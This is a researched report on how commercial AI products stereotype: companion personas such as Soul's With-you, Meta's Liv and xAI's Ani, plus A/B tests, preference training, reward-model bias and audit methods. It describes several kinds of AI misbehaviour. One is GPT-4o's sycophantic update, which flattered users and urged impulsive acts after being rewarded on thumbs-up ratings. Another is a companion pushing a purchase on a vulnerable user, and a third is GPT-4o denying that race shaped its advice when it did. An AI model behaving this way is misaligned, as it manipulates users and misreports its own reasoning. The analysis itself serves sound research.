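Companion apps sell AI boyfriends to women as well as AI girlfriends to men. In China, most people who use AI for romance are women, according to research cited in *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026). Their own study is about Soul, a Chinese social and dating app that reported 29.4 million monthly users in 2022 and introduced an AI companion feature in September 2024. Soul's AI boyfriend has a username that translates as "With-you".

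Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 people who had used With-you for at least three weeks, 15 of them women. They also analysed 56 of its public posts, and Lai kept a diary while talking to it for about four months. The posts describe a start-up founder who is 188 cm tall, has a commanding personality and wants "a little princess to spoil". He is the "bossy CEO" of East Asian romance fiction, a powerful, possessive and protective man.

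Soul offers basic companionship for free and charges for extras. A bar on the chat screen fills as the user and the boyfriend become closer, and users can pay to fill it faster or buy virtual gifts. These charges didn't fit the character very well, and one woman asked why a CEO wanted her money: "Shouldn't you be paying me?" Another confided in With-you when she was feeling vulnerable, and it suggested she buy a virtual teddy bear ice cream.

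Many of the women also disliked the bossiness itself. When one tried to slow the relationship down, With-you replied with lines such as "You're my woman". Another said it gave orders without considering her feelings. It used pet names from the first few exchanges, but the women expected intimacy to develop gradually.

Soul gave many users the same AI boyfriend, With-you, and some posted their chats where others could read them. Lai's diary describes anger at finding other women who called themselves With-you's wife. The chatbot's replies denied any other relationships. Users started to call it a "player", another stock character from romance, though Soul may not have intended this one.

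Lai and Cheon describe much of what the women did next as repair work. They rejected pet names, steered conversations towards neutral subjects, and repeated their names and other things they had already told With-you. One woman got around the filter on sexual language by asking for a hug or joking about doing squats in With-you's arms. Others resisted by treating the boyfriend as entertainment or as practice for real dating, or by investing less in the relationship.

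The women mostly valued things unrelated to the stereotype. They liked instant replies at two in the morning, a voice that paused and laughed, and the freedom to be in a bad mood without being judged. A character with a different personality could have offered all of this. Bossy CEOs are popular in fiction, so Soul had reason to expect that one would sell, but these interviews suggest that some users stayed in spite of him. Sixteen people are too few to show how common that was among Soul's millions of users, and anyone who found the character unbearable had probably left within three weeks.

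If an AI boyfriend forgets a woman's name, she has to send extra messages to tell it again. Conversation-turns per session (CPS), an engagement metric, would count those messages in the same way as messages she enjoyed sending, so it could hide the problem.

### Why Meta made Liv, and why it deleted it

Racial stereotypes are harder to connect to a commercial decision. The best-known case is Liv, an AI character whose Instagram profile described it as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". Liv was one of 28 AI characters that Meta created in 2023, according to Karen Attiah's Washington Post column *I talked to Meta’s Black AI character. Here’s what she told me* (2025).

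Meta has been open about wanting such characters to increase engagement. In late 2024 Connor Hayes, the vice president in charge of its generative AI products, told the Financial Times that Meta expected AI characters to have profiles and post content much as people do, and that it wanted to make its apps more "entertaining and engaging". Pixel Envy's *Meta Envisages Social Media Filled With A.I.-Generated Users* quotes the newspaper's description of this as an attempt to "drive engagement with its 3bn users". This doesn't explain why Meta made one of the characters a Black queer mother. It may have hoped to attract Black users, to look inclusive, or to have a varied cast.

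The interview prompted people to look for the characters Meta already had. Liv greeted Attiah with "spill the tea", slang for sharing gossip. When asked how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. Attiah called this "digital blackface", a term for non-Black people's use of Black speech, images and stereotypes online. Liv told Attiah that it was half Black and half white, but told a white journalist that it had grown up in an Italian American family.

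Meta wrote or at least approved Liv's profile, but the language model may have added the reference to fried chicken. The Italian American story also seems more likely to have been generated by the model than scripted. When a model's instructions say only that it is a Black mother, it has to fill in the other details, and its training data contains plenty of stereotypes. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that stating a companion's race in its instructions could be enough to change how submissive or aggressive it seemed. If the model did generate these details, much of the stereotyping came from its training data, even though Liv existed for commercial reasons.

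Liv's own explanation was that its creators were ten white men, a white woman and an Asian man, led by a "Dr. Rachel Kim". Attiah warned readers not to take this as fact. The same caution applies to "Grandpa Brian", another Meta character, which claimed to be a retired Black entrepreneur from Harlem. Ma (2025) recounts in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* that a CNN journalist asked Brian whether its goal was to make money for Meta. Brian agreed, and added that Meta wanted to increase advertising revenue by forming emotional connections with older users. This is weak evidence of Meta's intentions, because the question was leading and chatbots have no special knowledge of their makers' plans.

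In NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah agreed with the host that Meta might have meant Liv to stir up anger and collect data from that anger. The history of Meta's AI characters makes this unlikely. Users had almost universally ignored the characters, and the remaining characters stopped posting in April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. Meta had deleted many of the others but left Liv's profile up, and people could still chat with it.

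Meta deleted Liv's profile while Attiah was still chatting with it, after screenshots of such conversations had spread online. A Meta spokeswoman told CNN that the accounts were part of an early experiment and that the company was removing them to fix a bug that stopped people from blocking them. The bug may well have been real, but the timing suggests that bad publicity at least hurried the decision. Hardly anyone used Liv, so Meta lost almost no revenue by deleting it.

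### What Ani did for Grok

There is much less doubt about who wrote the stereotype in the case of Ani, an animated companion from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 xAI added companions to its chatbot, Grok, for subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $30 a month. Two were available at launch, Ani and a foul-mouthed red panda. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* describes Ani as a possessive goth anime girlfriend.

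404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website later exposed the instructions for Ani and several other personas. A copy posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt* gives Ani blonde ponytails and a short black dress. It tells the model to be the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship, to expect the user's undivided adoration, and to shout expletives when jealous. Unlike Liv's portrayal of a Black mother, which was left to the model, Ani's clingy behaviour was written into the prompt.

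The motive is also clearer than it was for XiaoIce. Former employees told The Washington Post, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, that xAI released sexualised companions as part of a push to make Grok more popular. Musk repeatedly championed a metric in meetings called "user active seconds", which measures how long people spend talking to the chatbot. An affectionate character that resents being ignored is an obvious way to increase that time.

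Ani attracted many downloads at first but had only a modest effect on sales. According to TechCrunch (2025), downloads of Grok's iPhone app rose by 40% the day after the companions launched, to 171,000, but revenue rose by only 9%, to $337,000. The extra revenue was roughly $27,000, the price of about 900 subscriptions, compared with nearly 50,000 extra downloads.

Grok 4, a better language model released five days before the companions, had increased revenue much more than they did. Within two days of its release, daily revenue had risen from $99,000 to $419,000, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike with “Waifu” Companion* (2025).

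A one-day comparison could underestimate Ani's value. Revenue was already falling from the Grok 4 peak, so it might have dropped further without the companions. People who had just subscribed to SuperGrok for Grok 4 could talk to Ani at no extra cost, and if Ani later kept them from cancelling, the benefit wouldn't appear for weeks. Longer-term figures look better. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) estimates that the app's monthly revenue after store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Appfigures credits Grok's new features and Musk's promotion of them, but its total combines the effects of Ani, Grok 4 and everything else that changed that summer.

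None of these figures measures the time users spend talking to Grok, which is what Musk reportedly cared about. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* quotes one devoted user, who talks to Ani every day and shares feedback in a private group chat with xAI employees, and another who regretted his sexual conversations with Ani.

xAI seems to have lost some engineers because of Ani. Herald Business reports that they left after the company assigned them to work on it instead of technical projects. Good AI engineers are expensive to replace, so any estimate of Ani's profit should include that cost.

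### Characters that users make

Companion app companies can profit from stereotypes that their users create. Linky, Paradot and HiWaifu all have marketplaces where people share their own characters. Rauh and colleagues found that all three display how many people use each character and how they rate it. The apps also reward creators with in-app currency, both for making characters and for making popular ones. The companies haven't explained how they rank the characters.

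The most detailed evidence about user-made characters comes from Character.AI, a platform with more than 20 million active users. For *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected the descriptions of 5.76 million characters. They compared 1,468 of the most popular characters with a random sample of 1,000, all written in English.

| Feature | Most popular | Random sample |
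|---|---|---|
| Includes a man (where the description states a gender) | 87% | 79% |
| Includes a woman (where the description states a gender) | 17% | 24% |
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession or jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |

The typical popular character is a man, often a romantic interest, which is very different from Linky's catalogue of half-dressed women. Where power is unequal, he usually has more than the user. About 8% of the popular characters belong to the mafia or another criminal gang. One character, with more than 25 million interactions, is a chief executive based on the Korean pop singer Jungkook. The user plays his assistant, and his opening message includes the line "Good girls don't talk back, do they?"

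People on Character.AI seek out domineering boss characters, while several women on Soul found theirs irritating. This may be because people on Character.AI chose that story and can switch to another character, whereas Soul's users wanted someone to talk to and the app gave them a CEO character. A company would be wrong to infer that a character popular in a marketplace would make a good default.

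The gap between the two samples could mean that people like possessive and violent characters more than creators realise, or that Character.AI shows people what is already popular, so that an early lead keeps growing. The popular characters had a median of about 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the random sample. Differences in quality alone seem unlikely to produce a gap that large, although many of the less popular characters may be private jokes or abandoned experiments. Character.AI could separate the two explanations by showing some users new characters in random order and recording which ones they chose.

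The descriptions also show only what creators wanted. Kieserman and colleagues didn't study the conversations that followed, in which users may have steered characters away from their descriptions. They supplemented the descriptions with Reddit posts, where many users asked for romance and sex, though others wanted help with writing stories or a parent figure to confide in.

In this marketplace, only 16% of the popular descriptions mentioned an ethnic identity, most often Japanese, while 88% mentioned a gender. The researchers thought there were too few mentions of ethnicity to analyse. Creators may convey race through pictures and names instead, or leave the language model to fill it in.

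Meta has also moved towards letting users create characters, launching a tool for this in July 2024. By the end of the year, people had used it to make hundreds of thousands of characters and had kept the vast majority private, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. A private character can't climb a ranking or earn its creator a reward, so any stereotypes it contains are probably there because the creator wanted them or the model supplied them.

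## How does market feedback reinforce stereotyped design?

Character.AI's rankings may keep some characters popular by showing them to more people. Companies also use people's reactions more deliberately, by comparing versions of a product and keeping the one that performs better, and by training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Either feedback loop could strengthen a stereotype that nobody at the company meant to promote, but researchers have observed only parts of each.

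### Why competition doesn't remove customers' prejudice

Both loops start from what customers like, and customers may like a product partly because of a prejudice. Gary Becker, who argued that competition punishes prejudiced employers, measured the strength of a prejudice by how much people would give up to avoid employing, working with or buying from a group (*Discrimination, Economic*, an encyclopedia entry).

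Competition does much less to curb discrimination by customers, as the travel agency's case suggested, and Becker expected it to last longer than discrimination by employers. The economist Kevin Murphy explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) that customers who would rather not deal with Black staff pay higher prices.

Customers who prefer a bot with a deferential female voice don't have to pay more for it, since male and female voices probably cost about the same. Becker described a similar situation in the labour market. If a minimum wage or an equal-pay law stops a minority's wages from falling, employers lose nothing by turning its members away, so they discriminate more. Among bot customers, Paradot's users were an exception, since they had to pay extra for white skin.

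Customers' bias benefits the firm and harms the group that the persona portrays. In Becker's model of the labour market, that group loses wages. A bot earns no wages, but it may spread a narrow or demeaning idea of the people it imitates. Those people may not be customers, so the firm's sales figures may not reflect the harm to them.

Firms may also act on prejudice they only expect customers to have. Marginal Revolution's *How much of racial discrimination stems from the customers?* (2014) quotes press coverage of a study by John Nunley and colleagues of job applications. The callback rate was 2.8 percentage points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants. The gap was 4.4 points for jobs described with words such as "customer" or "sales", and much smaller for jobs that mainly involved dealing with co-workers. This fits customer discrimination, but no customer had met the applicants,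 so the employers were guessing how customers would react or using them as an excuse for their own views.

Testing customers' reactions may not lead to fairer decisions than guessing them. J-PAL's *Online Customer Discrimination against Female Workers in Sub-Saharan Africa* describes an experiment in which Kelley and colleagues measured real purchases at the African travel agency, whose customers came from 70 countries. If the agency had treated the experiment as an ordinary A/B test, it would have given all its agents men's names.

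### How a small advantage becomes the default

An A/B test can favour a stereotype that many users dislike. In an invented example, an app's designers are choosing between a neutral voice and a stereotyped one, and they want to know how many users would stay for another year with each. Seventy percent of users slightly prefer the stereotyped voice, while the other 30% dislike it somewhat more strongly than the majority likes it.

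| Users | Share of all users | Stay with the neutral voice | Stay with the stereotyped voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 70% | 40% | 42% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 40% | 37% |
| All users together | 100% | 40% | 40.5% |

The last figure is a weighted average:

0.70 × 42% + 0.30 × 37% = 40.5%

The stereotyped voice wins, so the app makes it the default. Of every 1,000 users, the app keeps 294 from the majority and 111 others, so the majority now makes up about 73% of the 405 who remain. If the app repeats the test on them, the stereotyped voice wins by slightly more, 40.6% to 40%. Nobody's taste has changed, but many of the people who disliked the voice left before the second test.

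This drift is slow, and new users slow it further. If the app replaced everyone who left with new people, 70% of them from the majority, the majority's share would level off at about 72%. In this example, the first decision matters much more than the feedback that follows it. The drift would be faster if the voice also discouraged people from signing up, because the app would lose them before it could count them as users.

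The first decision depends on who is using the app at the time. With these numbers, the stereotyped voice does better whenever the majority makes up more than 60% of users. If an app launched with a 55–45 split, the neutral voice would lead by 40% to 39.75%. Two companies could therefore offer the same voices to groups with the same tastes, but end up with different defaults because the groups were present in different proportions.

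A test large enough to show that the stereotyped voice wins overall can also show which users it drives away. Detecting a half-point difference among all users takes about 154,000 people per version, by the rule of thumb from the discussion of sales calls. Detecting the three-point loss among the other 30% takes about 4,300 of them per version, or roughly 14,000 users of all kinds. The app would have more than enough data, but someone would need to know which users belonged to which group and check each group's results separately.

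Checking how preferences differ between groups might even be profitable. If the app could give each group the voice that suited it, 41.4% of users would stay, more than with either default. OpenAI's statement on its chatbot's personality, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly points out that "a single default can't capture every preference" when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. One solution would be to let users choose a voice. If a company instead guessed each person's choice from their identity, it would replace a single stereotype with a separate one for each group.

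Companies have documented separate steps of this loop. Salient compared voices on debt-collection calls and named a winner, and some clients of the Chinese supplier tried both genders early on. But no company appears to have published a series of tests in which a stereotyped persona won, was kept because it won, and then changed who used the product. The change in users is inferred from arithmetic, and the inference depends on people disliking a persona enough to leave.

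### How ratings change a chatbot's answers

In the second loop, users' approval changes the model itself. Preference training usually begins with people comparing two answers to the same prompt and picking the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, written *r*. The scores are meant to predict which answer people would pick, typically with this formula:

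P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = *e*^*r*(*A*) / (*e*^*r*(*A*) + *e*^*r*(*B*))

If 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, training pushes the reward model's score for A about 0.2 above its score for B, because *e*^0.2 / (*e*^0.2 + 1) is about 0.55. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices.

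A slight preference among raters can produce a strong bias in a chatbot's output. Suppose a chatbot writes stories about nurses, half of them women, and raters choose the stories about women 55% of the time. For each request, the system writes four drafts that differ only in the nurse's gender and keeps the one with the highest score. Then 15 out of 16 stories will be about a woman, because the nurse will be a man only if all four drafts are about men.

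Real drafts differ in many other ways, and developers usually limit how far training can change a model, so the effect would be weaker in practice. But the example shows why a chatbot won't necessarily reproduce the 55–45 split among its raters. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) points out that preference training depends on how a reward model ranks answers relative to each other. The 45% of raters who preferred the other story get little of what they wanted, much like the app's users who disliked the stereotyped voice.

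### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user approval distorting a chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why ChatGPT became more sycophantic after an update. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

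OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because users seemed to like it. It later said this was "the wrong call".

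This is useful evidence for both loops, since OpenAI relied on users' approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it. However, the case concerned flattery, not stereotypes. OpenAI's diagnosis is also tentative, because the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone.

Stereotypes may affect user feedback less than flattery does. Someone who receives a compliment can enjoy it at once and press the thumbs-up button. A story about a female nurse is unremarkable on its own, and the stereotype appears only when nearly every nurse is a woman. A user who sees one story therefore has little reason to rate it higher or lower for the nurse's gender. For the same reason, users are less likely to complain about a stereotype within days, as they could with flattery, so a company might take much longer to find it.

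### Do reward models prefer stereotyped answers?

Researchers have tested for stereotypes more directly in reward models than in the people whose ratings train them. It is also unclear how much the ratings reveal about what people want, so a stereotype in a reward model doesn't prove that customers wanted it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

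*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports the broadest test of reward models. The test used a standard collection of short contexts, each with one continuation that fits a stereotype and another that contradicts it, and recorded which one each reward model scored higher. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. The results were the same for occupational stereotypes. On race, seven models preferred the stereotype and seven preferred the contradicting continuation.

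The preferences were moderate. Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied five models closely, and the most biased chose the stereotype in about two-thirds of the gender pairs, where an unbiased model would choose it in half. An overall average can hide such preferences. Skywork-8B, a widely downloaded reward model, chose the stereotype in 64% of the gender pairs but only 43% of the race pairs. These tendencies largely cancelled out, so its rate across all pairs was about 51%.

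Results were less consistent in a second test, which used sentences that differed only in whether a pronoun was male or female. Six of the 16 models leaned towards the male version, four towards the female version, and six showed no clear preference. The model that had most strongly preferred gender stereotypes in the first test was almost perfectly balanced in this one, so a developer who ran only the second test would have concluded that the model was safe to use.

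Elle tested seven older reward models and found that their biases varied even more. One, Ultra RM, did well on questions that test for stereotyped assumptions, but consistently scored stereotyped sentence continuations higher than the alternatives. Several others seemed to have no preference among stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant continuations, which Elle thinks may be due more to a lack of ability than a lack of bias.

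The stereotypes may not come from the raters. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, and it can inherit stereotypes from that text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the choice of base language model predicted how well a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes better than the reward model's score on a standard benchmark did. If the stereotypes come mainly from the original text, they are a by-product of training data, and commercial feedback only fails to remove them.

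Neither team tested whether training a chatbot with these reward models makes its answers more stereotyped. The reward models' preference for gender stereotypes is well documented in their scores, but its effect on products remains an inference. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested models that developers had trained directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. These showed little preference for or against gender stereotypes.

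### Training that reduces stereotypes

Preference training can also reduce stereotyping, because developers choose what to ask raters and which answers to reward. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team at OpenAI, tested whether six of the company's models gave stereotyped answers to users of different apparent genders and races. Across 66 tasks and millions of interactions, it found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses reward signals, significantly reduced the bias. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but it had access to real conversations, which outside researchers rarely have.

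The improvement may be partly superficial. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, on data that included people's judgements of which answers were less harmful. They then tested the models for overt and covert racial bias. The overt test named a racial group and measured which personality traits and jobs the model associated with it. The covert test gave the model tweets in African American English or Standard American English, without mentioning race, and measured what it associated with the writer.

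All three training methods the researchers used changed the overt associations but barely affected the covert ones. Almost every model linked African American English with less prestigious jobs when the two sets of tweets had different content. If raters see only answers that mention race openly, they can't penalise a bias that appears when someone merely writes in a particular dialect. A company could therefore satisfy its raters and still treat customers differently based on how they write.

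Training can also overcorrect for one stereotype while strengthening another. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked 29 language models to choose between job candidates in 177 occupations. Models that had gone through alignment training, which teaches them to follow human norms and preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability.

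The researchers isolated the effect of training by comparing ten models with their earlier versions. Alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. These multiples are large partly because the earlier versions hardly responded to anything about the candidates. Training also made the models three to five times as sensitive to qualifications.

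Wang and colleagues suspect that this pattern comes from the training material. In the safety examples used for one open model, Olmo 3, statements supporting a group's equal standing were 40% rarer for disability than for race. If that is the cause, the pattern reflects which groups the developers thought to cover, and users' ratings had little effect on it. The pattern also doesn't look like a feedback loop of customers' prejudices, because human employers in earlier experiments gave equally qualified Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than white ones, the opposite of what the models did.

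### Guessing people's tastes from their identity

A chatbot can stereotype its users even if its own persona isn't stereotyped. To make answers feel personal, a company's chatbot has to work out what each user likes, and identity is an easy shortcut. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) tested seven popular models with 120,000 synthetic requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some hinted at it through dialect or a racially associated interest, and others gave no clue.

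The models responded strongly to a stated race. A Black student might get a list of historically Black colleges, which could be what someone who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" wants. But interests associated with a race also changed the advice, even though the user hadn't asked the model to consider race and might not belong to that group. Dialect had little or no effect. The descriptions were also sometimes stereotyped. For example, the models told Asian students more about science and technology courses and Black students more about agricultural ones.

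The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its advice. When GPT-4o denied this to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were still 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when users gave no sign of their race. The difference is small, but it means users can't find out by asking whether a recommendation is based on a stereotype.

Hiding one's race didn't lead to neutral advice either. Like the app with one voice, these models had a default that worked best for the majority. White users therefore got much the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while everyone else had to reveal more to get advice that suited them equally well.

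Over a longer conversation, a model's inference about which group a user belongs to can override what the user has said. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. The simulated users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. The study then examined the models' internal states to see which group each model had assigned the user to.

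All three models inferred users' identities from these details, especially their gender and race. For some groups, the inference persisted even when users had said they were something else. If a man said he was male and then talked about designing clothes, the model could still represent him internally as a woman. A chatbot that acted on this would be using a stereotype instead of what the user had told it.

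Many chatbots now store facts about users between conversations, so a wrong guess about a user could last. *PersistBench* (2026) tests for failures of long-term memory, including cases where stored beliefs or details about someone's identity influence an answer that should be neutral. OpenAI reported that memory had sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

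It can be hard to tell whether a chatbot has remembered a user's taste or assumed it, because both often lead to the same recommendation. If a teenage boy has said he likes football, a chatbot that recommends football might be using either what he said or his age and gender. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of personalisation, addresses this by giving its fictional users some tastes that go against stereotypes. If a chatbot recommends football to a boy who has only ever talked about ballet, it is clearly guessing from his age and gender.

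*Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a user's identity alone had little effect on how often models left out information the user needed for a decision. The researchers added one line to the model's memory, for example that the user had left school at 15, had a low income or spoke English as a second language. They expected this to make some models leave out important information at least 10 percentage points more often, but the largest increase was 8 points, and most were too small to distinguish from zero.

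The user's recorded preferences mattered far more. A stored preference raised one model's rate of leaving out important information from 16% to 64%. This suggests that a stereotype could do the most damage if a chatbot guessed a preference from someone's identity and then saved the guess as though the user had stated it. No study has yet followed a chatbot through both steps.

Whether companies profit from such guesses is also unknown. The studies by Kantharuban et al. and Neplenbroek et al. used scripted users, who can't press a thumbs-up button or cancel a subscription. Real users who find a guess flattering or convenient might reward it, while those who are misjudged might correct it, ignore it or leave. A company could find out by comparing how long each group stays, but if it looked only at the average, it could make the same mistake as the app with two voices.

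## How can stereotyping in AI products be measured?

Most audits change one detail, such as a character's race or the user's name, and compare many results, because a single answer rarely shows that a product is stereotyped. If a companion app's Asian character gives way in an argument, for example, a white character might have done the same, and the Asian character might not give way the next time.

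### Giving a persona a questionnaire

In *Stereotypically Yours*, the study of race-coded companions, Wang and colleagues asked language models to play people of different races and gave each persona a personality test. They described 300 people to each of three models, one for each combination of five racial groups, two genders, three income levels and ten age bands. They included nothing about personality in the prompt.

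Each persona filled in two questionnaires that psychologists use with people. One measures aggression on a scale from 29 to 145, and the other measures submissiveness from 16 to 80. The team ran both three times for every persona, 5,400 runs in all. They then estimated how much race changed the scores of men of the same age and income:

| Difference from white men | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
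|---|---|---|---|
| Submissiveness, Asian men | +5.9 | +11.8 | +5.0 |
| Aggression, Asian men | −10.3 | +9.2 | No clear difference |
| Aggression, Black men | No clear difference | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Aggression, Indigenous men | No clear difference | +32.5 | +10.3 |

All three models portrayed Asian men as more submissive than white men, but their results for aggression differed. Ministral's large gap in aggression between Indigenous and white personas came mostly from its unusually mild white personas, which scored 76 on average, compared with 94 and 97 in the other models. Its Indigenous personas averaged about 108, only slightly more than the other models' 103 and 107.

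Unlike a person, whose temperament is much the same each time they take a personality test, a model makes up the character afresh on each run, so its score might not measure anything stable. The researchers checked this with the intraclass correlation, which here is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between personas rather than between runs of the same persona. For a single run, it ranged from 0.33 for aggression in Qwen to 0.83 for submissiveness in Ministral.

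Averaging several runs makes the scores more reliable. If *r* is the reliability of one run, the reliability of the average of *k* runs is approximately:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Three runs raise Qwen's reliability from 0.33 to 0.60, and it would take about 19 runs to reach 0.90. The differences between racial groups were steadier than the scores of individual personas because each group's average combined 60 personas. Every racial difference in aggression that was statistically significant in one run was significant in all three.

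A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. All three models scored low-income personas higher than middle-income ones for both aggression and submissiveness, even though the two traits are near opposites. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were attributing low status in general. A simpler possibility is that the models gave some personas higher ratings whatever the statement said, which would raise both scores because agreeing with a statement usually counts towards the trait on either scale. This could also explain why Ministral scored every group of non-white men higher than white men on both traits, but not why GPT-5-nano scored Asian men higher for submissiveness and lower for aggression.

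The questionnaires therefore measure how a particular model fills in a form after a particular prompt, which is fairly stable. The audit didn't compare these answers with how readily the same character would give in to a user during a long conversation. It also prompted the models directly, whereas a companion app adds its own instructions, filters and memories of the user.

### Asking users what they notice

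The same team interviewed 12 people who used AI companions. Each chose a race and gender for a test companion, then chatted with two versions of it without knowing how they differed. One version had instructions to play the chosen race and bring it up naturally, and the other not to claim any race, even if the user asked.

Only one participant preferred the version that talked about its race. Some even thought the other version was better at playing the race they had chosen, although it wasn't playing any race. Any audit that relies on users to report stereotypes has this problem, because users may perceive a race in answers that contain no sign of one.

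Some participants also wanted the stereotypes. They expected women to be more emotional, and one man felt a Black companion should have been more ready to defend itself. Another participant worried that personas would be hard to tell apart without some stereotyping. A company that measured only satisfaction could therefore score well by confirming what users already believed. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common these expectations are, and most participants had never given their own companions a race.

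### When the scoring creates the result

In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) tested romantic personas on five of Meta's Llama models, which are now old. They told each model to be the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner, and described abusive or controlling behaviour by the user, such as being upset that dinner wasn't ready. The model then picked its emotional response from a list.

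Earlier research had classed the options by the gender that people associate with them. Anger and pride counted as male, and guilt, sympathy and happiness as female. Contempt, jealousy and distress counted as neutral. The stereotype score compared the persona with the same model when it had no persona:

score = (*P* − *B*) / *B*

*P* is the share of a persona's answers that match its own gender, and *B* is the share that match that gender when the model has no persona. In abusive situations, the gender-neutral "partner" had the highest score in most of the models. In controlling situations, the female personas generally scored highest, but those results weren't statistically significant overall.

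The genderless partner persona probably scores as the most stereotyped because its score rises when it chooses "neutral" emotions, which include distress, a natural response to abuse. In an invented example, a model without a persona picks neutral emotions 30% of the time and female ones 40% of the time. With either the partner or the girlfriend persona, it picks neutral emotions 45% of the time and female ones 30%. The partner scores +0.5 and the girlfriend scores −0.25, even though they gave the same answers.

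The individual emotions are more informative than the combined score. In abusive situations, the largest Llama 3 model chose anger more often when responding as a man, and distress much more often when responding as a woman or a partner. This fits the familiar stereotype of angry men and distressed women, but the score didn't count a girlfriend's distress as female.

The team also tested whether each persona would change its judgement of a situation to agree with the user. They expected female personas to be the most compliant, but in the Llama 3 models, male personas were the most easily swayed about whether behaviour was controlling. In Llama 2, the pattern was very different. One Llama 2 model left almost 90% of these questions about abuse unanswered, and it answered less often as a woman than as a man. If a model refuses more often in one role than another, comparing the remaining answers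 can be misleading.

### Playing voices to listeners

A questionnaire can't detect stereotyping in how a voice sounds, such as breathiness. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, by Alice Ross, Ariadna Sanchez and colleagues, examines how people hear the flirtatious voices that ElevenLabs sells. The researchers chose the most popular male and female voice in each of several categories, which gave them six flirtatious voices and four sold for jobs such as presenting. They played 30 clips to 120 people in the United States and Canada, who picked three adjectives for each clip from a list of 36.

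The flirtatious voices read both ElevenLabs' own suggestive scripts and a neutral passage used in speech research. This let the researchers separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the words:

| Flirtatious voices | Sexualised adjectives, suggestive script | Sexualised adjectives, neutral passage |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 57% | 36% |
| Male | 46% | 18% |

Five of the 36 adjectives counted as sexualised, so listeners choosing at random would have picked them 14% of the time. When the voices read the neutral passage, listeners chose sexualised adjectives at close to that rate for male voices and far more often for female voices. Across the whole test, they also chose submissive adjectives more often for female voices, and dominant and positive ones more often for male voices.

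ElevenLabs had described the female and male voices differently, so the gap doesn't show that people hear flirtation in women more readily than in men. The prompts for all three flirtatious female voices included breathiness, while the male voices were meant to be smooth or like aged whiskey. Researchers could isolate listeners' own stereotypes by generating a man's and a woman's voice from descriptions that differ only in the word for gender. To judge the product, though, it makes sense to test the voices that customers can buy.

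Small details of the test could also have affected the gap. With only three flirtatious voices of each gender, one unusual voice would make a big difference. "Exotic" counted as a sexualised adjective, so a listener who chose it because of The Parisian temptress's accent would have added to the female total.

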